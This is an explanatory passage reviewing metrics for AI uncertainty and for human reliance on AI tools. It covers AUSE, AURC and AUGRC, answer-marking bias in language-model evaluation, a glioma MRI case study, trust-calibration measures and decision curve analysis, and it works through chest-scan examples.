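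Researchers disagree about whether to use Spearman's correlation or AUSE. Kristoffersson Lind, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification Metrics for Deep regression*, call Spearman's correlation "in general unsuitable" and recommend AUSE. They tested both on artificial data with known noise and on a task of judging depth from pairs of images. On the artificial data, Spearman's correlation was unstable in small test sets and shrank to zero as the sets grew. On the image task, its values were tiny and varied too much between runs to be useful.

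Xiang, Barnes and colleagues (2023) reached the opposite conclusion in *Measuring and Modeling Uncertainty Degree for Monocular Depth Estimation*, which studies models that estimate depth from a single image. They argue that a more accurate model can get a lower AUSE even if its uncertainty estimates are no better at identifying its errors. They compared one of their models with another that had almost the same Spearman correlation. On KITTI, a set of driving scenes, their model was more accurate and had the lower AUSE, 0.24 against 0.33. On NYU, a set of indoor scenes, it was less accurate and had the higher AUSE, 0.15 against 0.13.

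Much of the conflict arises because Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues divide AUSE by the overall error, while Xiang and colleagues appear not to. Halving every error in the five-scan example would lower the undivided AUSE from 0.2 to 0.1 mm but leave the divided AUSE at 0.065 and Spearman's correlation at 0.8. Dividing the depth models' figures by their overall errors shrinks the gap between the two models from 38% to 15% on the driving scenes and from 22% to 2% on the indoor ones. The objection to AUSE is therefore sound for the undivided version but much weaker for the divided one.

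The objection to Spearman's correlation is sound when noise is the same everywhere. Errors then differ only by chance, so no stated uncertainty can rank them, and a perfect model gets a correlation near zero, just as a useless one does. AUSE is little better here, since even the true noise distribution scored 0.59 in the constant-noise test. Spearman's correlation also penalises a swap between two trivial errors as heavily as a swap between two serious ones.

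The wider claim that Spearman correlation is generally unsuitable has weaker support, because some of the reported figures are hard to believe. One model in the artificial tests had an AUSE of 0.007, which means its uncertainty put the errors in almost exactly the right order, yet its reported Spearman correlation was −0.04. In another test, where the noise level varied from place to place, the reported correlation between the true noise level and the errors was 0.03, but a direct calculation for noise of that shape gives about 0.5. These discrepancies suggest a fault in how the correlations were computed. Until someone explains them, the main reason to prefer the divided AUSE is that it gives large errors more weight.

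### The risk-coverage curve

A physician who checks the least certain readings and accepts the rest wants to know how many errors remain among those she accepts. A risk-coverage curve shows this for every possible cut-off. Coverage is the share of readings she accepts, starting with the most certain, and selective risk is the share of those that are wrong. Tool A's risk is 20% at any coverage. Tool B's risk is 0% up to 50% coverage, about 13% at 75%, and 20% when she accepts everything.

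The area under the curve (AURC) averages the risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. It is 0.20 for Tool A and 0.06 for Tool B. Unlike the AUROC, it gets worse when a tool makes more errors. Ding and colleagues recommended it for that reason. In their test with the spoiled answers, it rose by 38% while the AUROC improved. They add that coverage shows the cost of using a cut-off, because every reading below it needs an expert or some other expensive check.

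Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, found that the AURC seriously overweights errors among the most certain readings. Such an error counts in the selective risk at almost every cut-off, and at the strictest cut-offs it is divided by only a few accepted readings. With 100 readings, a single error in the most certain reading adds 0.052 to the AURC, while one in the fiftieth most certain adds 0.007.

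This can rank a worse tool higher. Suppose Tools C and D each read 20 scans, ordered from most to least certain. Tool C misreads four (the first and the last three), and Tool D misreads five (the ninth to the thirteenth).

| | Tool C | Tool D |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 75% |
| AUROC for errors | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| AURC (lower is better) | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| AUGRC (lower is better) | 0.06 | 0.12 |

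Tool D makes more errors than Tool C, and its uncertainty scores rank them hardly better than chance, but it has the better AURC solely because Tool C made one confident mistake.

The last row is the replacement that Traub and colleagues propose, the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve. At each cut-off, it divides the accepted errors by all the readings, including those set aside for checking. The result is the rate of undetected errors, averaged over every cut-off. Moving an error one place down the ranking then improves the score by the same amount wherever the error starts. For readings that are simply right or wrong, the AUGRC follows from accuracy and AUROC:

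AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × accuracy × (1 − accuracy) + ½(1 − accuracy)².

Tool A has an AUGRC of 0.10 and Tool B has one of 0.05. If the physician chose her cut-off at random, then for every 100 readings a tool produced, she would accept an average of 10 wrong ones from Tool A and 5 from Tool B. Even if a tool ranked 20 errors in 100 readings perfectly, its AUGRC would be 0.02, because the most lenient cut-offs would still let some errors through.

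The choice of measure affects published comparisons. Traub and colleagues ranked 13 ways of scoring confidence on six image data sets, and the top three changed on five of the six when they replaced the AURC with the AUGRC. In one case, a method had the better AURC even though it was less accurate and worse at ranking its errors. The other method's AURC was worse because of a few confident failures, out of 446, on images that were ambiguous or wrongly labelled. Labelling mistakes in a test set can therefore worsen a tool's AURC.

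The AURC's emphasis is sometimes right, though. A physician who will accept only the eight most certain of 20 scans should prefer Tool D, which has no errors among them, to Tool C, which has one. An average over all cut-offs includes many she would never use. If she knows which cut-offs she might use, she can compare the tools over that range, and Traub and colleagues suggest a partial AUGRC for this purpose.

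### When the answer key is biased

All these measures require each reading to be marked right or wrong. When a language model answers in sentences, developers usually use a program to mark thousands of answers, for instance by counting how many words an answer shares with a reference answer. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) shows that marking answers this way can determine which uncertainty method appears best.

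Random marking mistakes do little harm to a comparison, because they pull every method's AUROC towards 0.5 without favouring any method. The comparison becomes biased when the marking mistakes and the uncertainty scores depend on the same thing. The worst case that Santilli and colleagues found was when both depend on the length of the answer.

One common uncertainty score comes from the probability of the whole answer, which is the product of the probabilities of its words or word fragments. If each fragment has a probability of 95%, a ten-fragment answer has a probability of 60% and a forty-fragment answer has 13%, so long answers look uncertain even when they are correct. Word-overlap marking also penalises length. If the reference answer is "Canberra" and the model replies "The capital of Australia is the city of Canberra", only one word in nine matches. The overlap score is 0.2, below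 the usual pass mark of 0.5, so the program marks the correct answer wrong. Because that answer also has high uncertainty, the evaluation wrongly credits the uncertainty method with detecting an error.

Santilli and colleagues tested eight uncertainty methods on four language models and four sets of questions, using seven ways of marking the answers. The methods ranked differently depending on how the answers were marked. As a control, they used answer length alone as the uncertainty score. Length performed about as well as real methods when a program marked answers by similarity to the reference, but came last when another language model judged them. On 450 answers that human annotators had marked, the language-model judges agreed with the annotators more closely than the other ways of marking did.

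They therefore recommend using language-model judges, after checking them against human markers on each new task. They also see a risk in using the same model to judge the answers and supply the uncertainty, since its errors in the two roles could again be correlated. The same problem affects any tool that gives its readings in prose, including agents that investigate security alerts. A high AUROC for such a tool is only as reliable as the marking, and a buyer should ask how it compares with the AUROC for answer length alone.

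### Brain tumours

In *Towards Trustworthy AI for Glioma Diagnosis*, Mosquera Rojas, van der Voort and colleagues (2026) applied several of these measures to a tool that reads MRI scans of gliomas, an aggressive type of brain tumour. The tool outlines the tumour and predicts three properties that guide treatment: whether the IDH gene is mutated, whether chromosome arms 1p and 19q are both missing, and the tumour's grade. They trained it on 1,466 cases and tested it on 236 from other collections, though not every test case had an answer for every property.

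To estimate uncertainty, they ran the network 30 times on each case, switching off a random quarter of its units each time, and averaged the resulting probabilities. A case counts as uncertain when the averaged probabilities are spread widely across the possible answers. They then tested how well this uncertainty identified the network's errors.

| Task | Error rate | AUROC for errors (95% interval) | Average precision | Lift |
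|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDH mutation | 18% | 0.73 (0.62–0.82) | 0.42 | 2.4 |
| 1p/19q loss | 10% | 0.84 (0.76–0.91) | 0.37 | 3.6 |
| Grade | 29% | 0.78 (0.72–0.84) | 0.59 | 2.0 |
| Tumour outline | 17% | 0.95 (0.92–0.98) | 0.82 | 5.0 |

Average precision suits tasks where errors are rare. An evaluator ranks the cases from most to least uncertain, goes down the ranking, notes at each error what share of the cases so far were errors, and averages those shares. Lift divides this average by the error rate, so a lift of 1 is no better than picking cases at random. For IDH mutation, a clinician who checked the cases in order of the tool's uncertainty would find errors at roughly 2.4 times the random rate.

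The uncertainty was most useful for the outline, where a failure meant poor overlap with the reference outline. But it was useful only when the researchers averaged it over the predicted tumour. When they averaged it over the whole brain, it had almost no relation to the quality of the outline, probably because most of the brain is easy background. A maker who offers a single uncertainty per scan has to make choices like this, which the operator will not see.

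More elaborate methods did not consistently improve the results. Training five networks instead of one gave similar results, as did separating uncertainty due to ambiguous images from uncertainty due to the model's limited knowledge. A "trust score", which added uncertainty about the outline to uncertainty about the diagnosis, did slightly better for 1p/19q loss and no better overall for the other two properties.

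The 1p/19q prediction has the best AUROC of the three and the best AURC, at 0.03. However, only 25 of the 230 patients had the loss, so a program that answered "intact" for everyone would be right 89% of the time, and the tool was right 90% of the time. Its reported accuracy figures imply that it missed about 22 of the 25. Its uncertainty did tend to be higher on those patients, which would help a clinician who rechecked the uncertain cases, but a buyer who saw only the ranking scores would not learn that the tool finds so few of them. The AURC doesn't reflect this problem because, in the form used here, it counts all errors equally and these errors are rare.

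The study also did not measure clinicians' behaviour. It shows that the tool's uncertainty could direct attention to the right cases, but not whether clinicians would act on it.

### Knowing when to stop

A physician can use a ranking to decide which scans to check first, but she can't tell from it when to stop. Even if a tool put every wrong reading ahead of every right one, she could not know after the twentieth scan whether she had seen the last error. A run of correct readings would be encouraging, but with an imperfect ranking another error could always follow.

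To decide when to stop checking, an operator needs to know the error rate among the readings she would leave unchecked. Estimating it requires cases with known answers and amounts to a calibration check at a single level of confidence. To be 95% sure that fewer than 1 in 100 of the unchecked readings are wrong, she would have to verify about 300 of them and find no errors. How low the rate should be depends on how much harm a missed error would do and how much work an extra check takes.

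A cut-off may also fail on new kinds of cases even when uncertainty still ranks the errors well. In *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models*, Tolloso, Bacciu and Bonati (2026) trained models to predict the energy of molecules, then tested them on arrangements of atoms with higher energies than any in training. The models ranked their errors better than before, as measured by AUSE, but they badly underestimated how large the errors had become. As a result, their calibration error grew about fourfold or sevenfold, depending on the training method. Recalibrating the models on familiar cases did not fix this. An operator who kept the old cut-off would have accepted predictions with much larger errors than she expected.

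The view that uncertainty should single out the errors is strongest where the amount of checking is fixed in advance. A physician who has time to check 50 scans per shift doesn't need the uncertainty values to decide when to stop, so she loses little if they are inaccurate. But the tool's ranking of scans by uncertainty must hold for her own patients, and it may not. *Uncertainty Quantification Using Neural Networks for Molecular Property Prediction* (2020) compared methods on five sets of molecules and found that the Spearman correlation between uncertainty and error varied widely between and within the sets and was occasionally negative. On one set, a method that ranked errors more reliably elsewhere made larger errors than average in its most confident predictions.

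## The view that operators' trust should follow the tool's reliability

Specialists in human factors, who study how people work with machines, want to know how often operators follow a tool's mistakes as well as how often the tool makes them, because a wrong reading usually does harm only when someone acts on it. Suppose one chest-scan tool misreads 5 scans in 100, and physicians catch four out of five of its mistakes. A second tool misreads only 3 in 100, but physicians trust it so much that they catch just one mistake in five. The second tool is more accurate, but it leads to 2.4 wrong decisions per 100 scans, compared with 1 for the first.

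On this view, a tool is safe in use only if people rely on it in line with what it can do. Following an 80% reliable tool 80% of the time is not the way to do this. Suppose a physician is right on 70% of scans by herself and can't tell which of the tool's readings are wrong. She would be right on 80% of scans if she always followed the tool, but on only 78% if she followed it on a random 80% of scans and used her own opinion on the rest. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) distinguish random errors from errors with a pattern that people can learn to recognise. If a tool's errors are random, operators should always follow it if it is more accurate than they are, and otherwise ignore it. Judging case by case can help only if they can recognise some of the errors.

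### Match, resolution and specificity

Lee and See's review is the usual starting point for this view. In it, "calibration" means the match between a person's trust and a system's capabilities, and does not refer to the tool's stated confidence.

An operator's trust should match a tool's reliability on each kind of case, not just on average. Suppose a tool is right on 95% of X-rays taken standing up and 65% of those taken in bed, and a hospital has equal numbers of each. A physician who expects it to be right 80% of the time on both kinds is correct overall, but she will doubt too many readings of the first kind and accept too many of the second. Lee and See use "resolution" to mean how finely trust distinguishes levels of capability. If the physician expected 82% on the standing X-rays and 78% on the others, she would rank them correctly, but her trust would still have poor resolution because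 a 30-point difference in capability would change it by only 4 points.

Trust can also be more or less specific. With high functional specificity, a physician trusts particular functions of a tool to different degrees. She might trust hChestXR's score for pneumothorax and doubt its scores for some of the other seven findings. With high temporal specificity, her trust changes when the tool's capability changes, for instance after a software update or while an X-ray machine is faulty. A single trust rating at the end of a shift averages over every function and every hour, so it can't measure specificity of either kind.

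### Asking operators how much they trust the tool

Most questionnaires ask people to rate their agreement with a few statements. Schemmer and colleagues used four, each rated from 1 to 7, including "In my opinion, the AI is trustworthy" and "I trust the AI to keep my best interests in mind." The answers agreed closely with one another, which suggests that the statements measure something in common, but not necessarily what people believe about the tool's accuracy.

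Wischnewski and colleagues found many such scales in their survey of 96 studies, which they presented at the 2023 CHI conference on human-computer interaction. The most popular, used in 16 studies, was the Trust in Automation Scale by Jian and colleagues. Some researchers asked a single question of their own, which is less reliable but interrupts the operator less. Many of the longer scales cover how well a system performs, how well people understand its workings, and what its makers intended, but few studies analysed these separately. A physician may give a tool a high total score because she approves of its purpose, even if she doesn't know how often it is right.

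Researchers need to measure trust and reliability in the same unit to find the gap between them. If a physician estimates that 90% of a tool's readings are right, and 80% are, she over-trusts it by 10 percentage points. An average trust rating of 5.5 on a scale from 1 to 7 can't be compared with 80% in this way. Rescaling it to run from 0 to 1 gives 0.75, but someone who scores 0.75 doesn't necessarily expect the tool to be right three times in four.

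Most of the studies in the survey avoided this problem by comparing groups. One study gave different participants systems that were 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% reliable. Researchers using this method conclude that trust is aligned if people trust the more reliable systems more. Wischnewski and colleagues object that the comparison only shows whether people rank systems correctly. Everyone might over-trust all four systems and still rank them in the right order.

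Other studies measure the correlation between trust and reliability, often changing the system's reliability while the same person is using it. A high correlation shows that trust moves with reliability, but not that it moves by the right amount. Trust ratings that rise only from 70% to 73% as reliability rises from 60% to 90% can correlate perfectly with reliability, and so can ratings that change too much.

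A further 18 papers compared people's behaviour with an ideal. In one, participants searched images for dangerous vehicles and could delegate images to an automated aid. They earned credit for speed and accuracy, so the researchers could work out how much delegation was best. In one condition, delegating 18 images counted as over-trust and delegating 10 as under-trust. This method can detect both errors, but someone who delegates 18 images may be saving effort rather than over-trusting the aid.

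The survey found that people generally trust reliable systems more than unreliable ones. Some studies also found that people trusted poor systems too much and good systems too little, which is what poor resolution would produce. Trust fell sharply when a system became less reliable and did not recover as much when it improved. Attempts to correct people's trust with explanations, confidence displays or feedback had mixed results.

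These findings come from narrow conditions. Wischnewski and colleagues found no field studies and only two papers in medicine, and few of the studies recruited experts, even for tasks that require expertise. Researchers also cannot assume that people's ratings reflect their behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the correlation between how much people said they relied on an AI system and how often they followed it was only 0.43.

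### Recording what operators do

The simplest behavioural measure is the agreement rate, the share of an operator's final decisions that match the tool's readings. A hospital can compute it from its logs, but agreement alone doesn't show that the operator relied on the tool. The switching rate is more informative. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines it as the share of initial disagreements in which the person adopts the system's answer.

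Measuring whether operators' trust follows the tool's reliability requires a two-step protocol in which the operator answers, sees the tool's reading and then answers again. Schemmer and colleagues took this design from research on how people use advice from other people. Without the first answer, researchers can't tell whether the tool's reading caused the operator's mistake or the operator would have made it anyway.

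Suppose an operator and a tool both answer the same 100 yes/no questions, such as whether a scan shows a pneumothorax. The operator keeps her answer whenever the tool gives the same one.

| First answer and tool's reading | Cases | What the operator does | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 60 | Keeps her answer | 60 |
| Only the tool right | 20 | Switches in 15 | 15 |
| Only the operator right | 10 | Holds firm in 4 | 4 |
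| Both wrong | 10 | Keeps her answer | 0 |
| Total | 100 | | 79 |

The operator would have been right in 70 cases without the tool, and the tool is right in 80. She ends up agreeing with it in 91 cases and switches in 21 of the 30 disagreements, a rate of 70%. Neither figure shows whether she switched in the right cases. Schemmer and colleagues propose two ratios for this purpose:

relative AI reliance = switches to a right reading / cases where only the tool was right = 15/20 = 0.75

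relative self-reliance = refusals of a wrong reading / cases where only the operator was right = 4/10 = 0.40.

Low relative AI reliance is a sign of under-reliance, and low relative self-reliance is a sign of over-reliance. Both ratios leave out the 70 cases where the operator and the tool agreed from the start, because those cases don't show whether she relied on the tool. In the 10 cases where both were wrong, the tool's agreement may have stopped her from looking again, and neither ratio would reflect that.

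An operator who always switches to the AI's advice scores 1 on AI reliance and 0 on self-reliance, and one who never switches scores the reverse, so researchers need to report both. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples led to higher relative AI reliance than feature-based explanations, but also to lower relative self-reliance than no explanation. A combined score can hide a drop in self-reliance. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, so the gain came from following right advice more often.

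Even the two ratios are easy to misread. Schemmer and colleagues had 199 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from a program that was normally right 86% of the time. To get enough errors to study, the researchers chose reviews so that the program was right on only half of them. When the advice came without explanations, participants rejected wrong advice 72% of the time, which the researchers took as a sign that participants could recognise it. But they also rejected right advice 70% of the time, so they mostly kept their first answer whatever the program advised.

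### Separating ability from inclination

Signal detection theory provides a way to separate how well an operator distinguishes right readings from wrong ones and how inclined she is to accept readings in general. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied it to human oversight, and Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, built on their approach to analyse how people take advice. Among the disagreements, following a right reading counts as a hit and following a wrong one as a false alarm. The hit rate is therefore the same as relative AI reliance, and the false alarm rate is 1 minus relative self-reliance. The operator's sensitivity, *d′*, and her bias, *c*, are

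*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false alarm rate)

*c* = −½ [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false alarm rate)],

where *z* converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A *d′* of 0 means that she follows wrong readings as often as right ones. A negative *c* means that she leans towards accepting readings, and a positive one that she leans towards rejecting them.

In the 100-case example, the hit rate is 0.75 and the false alarm rate is 0.60, so *d′* = 0.67 − 0.25 = 0.42 and *c* = −0.46. The operator tends to accept readings and is poor at telling right ones from wrong ones. Under the model's assumptions, given one right reading and one wrong one, she would pick the right one about 62% of the time. The average rates in the hotel-review experiment give a *d′* of about 0.04 without explanations and 0.23 with explanations that highlighted the words behind the program's verdict,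 so participants had almost no ability to tell good advice from bad without the explanations and only a little with them.

Berger and colleagues combined ten data sets with a total of more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people, on tasks ranging from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting deepfakes. When the AI disagreed with people's first answers, they adopted its advice in 34% of the cases where it was right and rejected it in 80% of the cases where it was wrong. These averages correspond to a *d′* of about 0.43, so people were about as poor at telling right advice from wrong as in the 100-case example. But their *c* was +0.63, which means they leaned towards rejecting the advice.

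This difference in inclination affects accuracy. Berger and colleagues assume that people keep their answer when the AI agrees with it. The number of right final answers is then

both right + only tool right × hit rate + only operator right × (1 − false alarm rate).

For the operator in the example, this is 60 + 20 × 0.75 + 10 × 0.40 = 79. An operator with the average rates from the ten data sets would get 60 + 20 × 0.34 + 10 × 0.80, or about 75. The second operator would be wrong in about four more cases, even though she is just as good at telling readings apart.

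Schemmer and colleagues set a demanding standard, under which reliance is appropriate only if the operator and the tool together do better than either would alone. The operator in the example misses it by two cases, since she gets 79 right with the tool and the tool alone gets 80. If she held firm in 6 of the 10 cases instead of 4, she would get 81.

But she might also get more cases right by resisting the tool less. The tool is right in two-thirds of their disagreements, and she can barely tell which two-thirds. If all errors are equally serious, the best she can do with a *d′* of 0.42 is to accept about 97% of the right readings and 92% of the wrong ones, which would give her an average of 80.1 right answers. Her relative self-reliance would then be only 0.08, which looks like severe over-reliance. Low self-reliance therefore doesn't prove that an operator is using a tool badly, and a measure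 based on the payoffs of her decisions would not lower her score for it.

### Odds ratios for automation bias and conservatism bias

Another pair of measures comes from Cabitza and colleagues (2023). Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, in *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (2026), give them as

automation bias = odds(operator right at first, tool wrong, operator wrong at the end) / odds(operator right at first, tool wrong, operator right at the end)

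conservatism bias = odds(operator wrong at first, tool right, operator wrong at the end) / odds(operator wrong at first, tool right, operator right at the end).

Dividing the counts in the 100-case example gives an automation bias of 6/4 = 1.5 and a conservatism bias of 5/15 = 0.33. A value above 1 means the operator makes that kind of mistake more often than she avoids it. This operator accepts both wrong and right readings more often than she rejects them.

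Calculated this way, the odds ratios contain the same information as the two reliance ratios, because 1.5 is 0.60/0.40 and 0.33 is 0.25/0.75. But Fregosi and colleagues do not specify which total to use for the odds. Using all 100 cases gives 1.53 and 0.30, while using the total within each type of disagreement gives 2.25 and 0.11. In all three versions the first ratio is above 1 and the second is below 1, so the direction of the bias is clear, but values from two studies are comparable only if both used the same total.

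Fregosi and colleagues also use a measure that includes the cases where the operator and the tool agree. It gives credit when both are right and the operator becomes more confident, or when both are wrong and she becomes less confident. This partly fills the gap left by the reliance ratios, but the operator has to rate her confidence twice for every case.

Raees and Papangelis show that these schemes use different terms for the same behaviour. When an operator rightly switches to the tool's answer, one scheme classifies it as "correct AI reliance" and another as "beneficial over-reliance". Readers therefore have to check whether a figure for over-reliance covers only mistakes. Raees and Papangelis also note that there is little research on whether these measures are valid across fields.

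### Do the scores measure the operator or the tool?

Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, object that trust-alignment scores mix what the user does with how accurate the model is. If a physician accepts the model's reading, the score counts this as proper trust when the reading is right and as over-trust when it is wrong, even though she may have had the same reasons and information in both cases.

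Suppose an operator cannot tell the tool's right readings from its wrong ones and switches to its answer in 70% of disagreements. If the tool is right in 20 of 30 disagreements, she makes 17 appropriate choices on average, or 57%. After an update, the tool is right in 25 of 30, and her score rises to 63% although her behavior has not changed.

The objection is sound for any score that combines the two kinds of case. It is weaker for relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, which would stay at 0.70 and 0.30 after the update. But even these two measures can change with the tool. If an update removes the errors easiest to notice, a vigilant operator's relative self-reliance will fall because the remaining errors are harder to catch.

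A defender of trust alignment can reply that it has to depend on both the operator and the tool because it is meant to describe the relation between them. That is a good answer for a hospital deciding whether its physicians and a particular product work safely together. It doesn't help a researcher who wants to know whether a new display has changed people's behaviour, which was closer to Ahn and colleagues' question.

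They used the weight of advice instead, which applies when both the person and the tool give numbers:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (tool's answer − first answer).

If a physician first puts the chance of pneumothorax at 40%, sees the tool's estimate of 80% and settles on 60%, the weight is 20/40 = 0.5. The weight is 0 if she ignores the tool and 1 if she adopts its answer. Ahn and colleagues call weights above 1 overshooting, because the person moves past the tool's answer, and weights below 0 contradicting, because the person moves away from it. The formula does not include the correct answer, so the tool's accuracy cannot affect the weight directly.

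In their experiments, 1,511 people predicted how likely couples who had met at speed-dating events were to want a second date, first alone and then with an AI prediction. Participants gave the AI's advice more weight when they learned the actual outcome after each case, while explanations had no robust effect. Outcome feedback improved their predictions only modestly, possibly because it led people to overshoot the AI's answer in some cases and contradict it in others. This pattern was visible in the weights but would not have appeared in a simple record of whether people accepted the advice.

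The measure is weak because a high weight may be wise or foolish. With yes/no answers, each disagreement has a weight of 0 or 1, so the average is the switching rate, which is 0.70 for the operator in the 100-case example. An operator who switched in all 20 cases where only the tool was right, and in 1 of the 10 where only she was right, would also have an average weight of 0.70 and would get 89 answers right. One who switched in 11 of the 20 and all of the 10 would have the same average but get 71 right. The weight of advice leaves out the tool's accuracy, which is needed to judge whether trust is aligned.

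The measure is also unstable when the physician's first answer is close to the tool's. If she starts at 78%, the tool displays 80% and she settles on 75%, her weight is −1.5, although she moved only 3 points. If her first answer matches the tool's, the weight is undefined.

### Measuring the gap during use

All these measures summarise a session after it has ended. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built a chatbot that estimates the gap between trust and trustworthiness during the conversation. After each response, it updates its estimate of the user's trust, based mostly on whether the user accepted the response and partly on ratings. It estimates the system's trustworthiness separately, from evidence about the system's performance. Both estimates are on a scale from 0 to 1. If trust exceeds trustworthiness by more than a threshold (0.06 for legal tasks, 0.07 for financial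 ones and 0.08 for hiring), the chatbot treats this as over-trust and warns the user to check the output. If trust falls below trustworthiness by more than the same threshold, it treats this as under-trust and reassures the user that the system generally performs well.

In a trial with 15 people and 144 recorded steps, both estimates had problems. The trustworthiness estimate started at 0.925, the underlying model's score on a general knowledge test, and changed only when a human observer recorded a strength or a flaw. Every session therefore began in "under-trust" before the chatbot had answered anything. One participant in the legal task started with an estimated trust of 0.66, about 0.27 below the trustworthiness estimate. The trust estimate did not change in 16 of the 25 cases where the observer recorded a drop in quality. Participants may have missed those flaws, or the estimate may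 have been too coarse to register their reaction.

The order of updates also created false alarms. The observer recorded a flaw before the participant saw the response, so the trustworthiness estimate fell one step before the participant could react. The system could then briefly diagnose over-trust in someone who was about to notice the problem. Participants could also see both estimates as they worked, so their ratings may have partly reflected the system's figures for its own trustworthiness. This would narrow the gap without making their trust better founded.

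## The view that only the quality of decisions counts

A hospital buys a chest-scan tool to reduce harm to patients. Advocates of this view say that low calibration error, a good ranking of errors and well-matched operator trust are useful only if they serve that purpose. They would judge a metric by whether tools with better scores lead to better outcomes. They would consider it a failure if patients did worse at hospitals that chose the tool with the better score.

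### What the two chest-scan tools cost to use

Suppose a physician can check any reading at a loss of 1, a check always catches an error, and each error she misses is a loss of 8. Checking then lowers her expected loss whenever the chance of an error is above 1 in 8, or 12.5%. Tool A's 80% confidence implies a 20% chance of error on every reading, so she checks all 100, for a total loss of 100. With Tool B, she accepts the 50 readings marked 90% and checks the 50 marked 70%, which catches all 20 errors for a total loss of 50. Tool A has the better expected calibration error (ECE), but her loss is twice as large when she uses it.

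Suppose a missed error costs 12. Checking is then worthwhile when the chance of error is above 8.3%. Tool B's 90% implies a 10% chance of error, so she checks every scan, at a total cost of 100. Half of those checks are wasted, because every reading marked 90% is right. If the maker corrects the display to 100% and 60%, she goes back to checking half of the scans and her cost falls to 50.

| Cost of a missed error | Check if the chance of error is above | Tool A | Tool B as displayed | Tool B corrected |
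|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | 60 | 60 | 50 |
| 4 | 25% | 80 | 50 | 50 |
| 8 | 12.5% | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 12 | 8.3% | 100 | 100 | 50 |

When the loss from a missed error is 3, Tool B misleads her in the other direction. She ought to check its readings marked 70%, because 40% of them are wrong. But the display implies that only 30% are, so she checks nothing and misses all 20 errors.

Both earlier views about the tool's confidence are therefore partly right. Tool B can save the physician money because its confidence separates errors from correct readings, and no correction to Tool A's display could do that. But when a missed error costs 3 or 12, she gets the saving only if Tool B's confidence is also calibrated.

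### Net benefit and decision curves

Medical statisticians have a standard way to make such comparisons without settling on one cost. Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced it in 2006 under the name of decision curve analysis. They start from the threshold probability *p*ₜ at which a physician would just be willing to act, and use it to weigh unnecessary actions against necessary ones:

net benefit = true positives / *n* − (false positives / *n*) × *p*ₜ / (1 − *p*ₜ).

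In the checking example, a true positive is a wrong reading that the physician checks, and a false positive is a right reading that she checks. If a missed error is 8 times as bad as a check, *p*ₜ is 1/8 and each unnecessary check cancels 1/7 of the benefit of catching an error. With Tool B, she catches 20 errors and makes 30 unnecessary checks in 100 readings, so the net benefit is 0.20 − 0.30/7 = 0.157. This is equivalent to catching 15.7 errors in 100 readings with no unnecessary checks. Checking everything, as she does with Tool A, gives 0.20 − 0.80/7 = 0.086, and checking nothing gives 0.

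A decision curve plots a tool's net benefit at every plausible threshold, next to the curves for acting on everyone and acting on no one. A tool is useful only where its curve is above both. Tool A's curve never is, since its display gives the physician no reason to treat one scan differently from another. Tool B's curve is above both between thresholds of 10% and 30%, and the corrected version's is at any threshold up to 40%. Each physician can find her own threshold on the chart, so the analyst doesn't have to choose one for her. If the curves of two tools cross, however, neither tool is better at every threshold, and the buyer has to decide which thresholds matter.

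### Which metrics rank tools as decisions would?

Schneider and colleagues turn the demand behind this view into a definition. They consider yes/no decisions, such as whether to order a CT, and describe the costs by a single number *c*, the cost of a false alarm divided by the sum of the costs of a false alarm and a miss. This number is also the probability above which acting makes sense, so it is 0.1 for the physician who considers a miss nine times as harmful as an unnecessary CT. A metric *M*, for which lower is better, is decision-aligned if there is some set of weights π(*c*) and some strictly increasing function *h* such that

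*h*(*M*) = ∫ (average cost of the decisions at *c*) × π(*c*) d*c*

for every set of predictions the tool could make. The function *h* only changes the scale. A decision-aligned metric therefore ranks any two tools exactly as their average costs would, if the weights describe how often each kind of decision comes up. Unlike Hu and Wu's calibration decision loss, such a metric also penalises a tool for being uninformative.

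ECE fails this test because the effect of changing one prediction depends on the other predictions in its bin. Suppose four X-rays have scores in the bin from 70% to 80%, and three of them show a pneumothorax. The tool's maker then raises one score from 74% to 78%. If the other three scores are 74%, the bin's average rises from 74% to 75%, the true rate, and the ECE improves from 0.01 to 0. If the other three are 76%, the average rises from 75.5% to 76.5%, and the ECE worsens from 0.005 to 0.015. But the harm from a treatment decision about that patient depends only on her own score and condition, so no weighting of harms can reproduce a metric that reverses in this way.

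Scores that measure how well uncertainty ranks the errors have the same problem, because the effect of changing one reading's confidence depends on which other readings it moves past in the ranking. Schneider and colleagues also show that none of the usual metrics is aligned with decisions that pick a fixed number of the most promising cases. They did not analyse a physician who checks a fixed number of the most uncertain readings, and her decisions do depend on how the readings compare. The AUGRC, which averages the undetected errors over every possible cut-off, is aligned with her decisions by construction if every amount of checking is equally likely. The case against ranking scores is therefore strong for a physician who uses a fixed confidence threshold, but weak for one who has a fixed amount of time for checking.

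Three common metrics pass the test for yes/no decisions, but their implied weights are odd.

- Accuracy puts all the weight on *c* = 0.5, where a miss and a false alarm are equally bad.
- The Brier score weights every value of *c* equally, so half of its weight goes to decisions in which a false alarm is worse than a miss.
- Log loss, which penalises a tool by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true answer, has weights of 1/(*c*(1 − *c*)), which grow without limit towards 0 and 1.

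Log loss gives slightly more weight to decisions in which a miss is 99 to 999 times as bad as a false alarm than to decisions in which a miss is one to nine times as bad. Few buyers would choose such weights on purpose.

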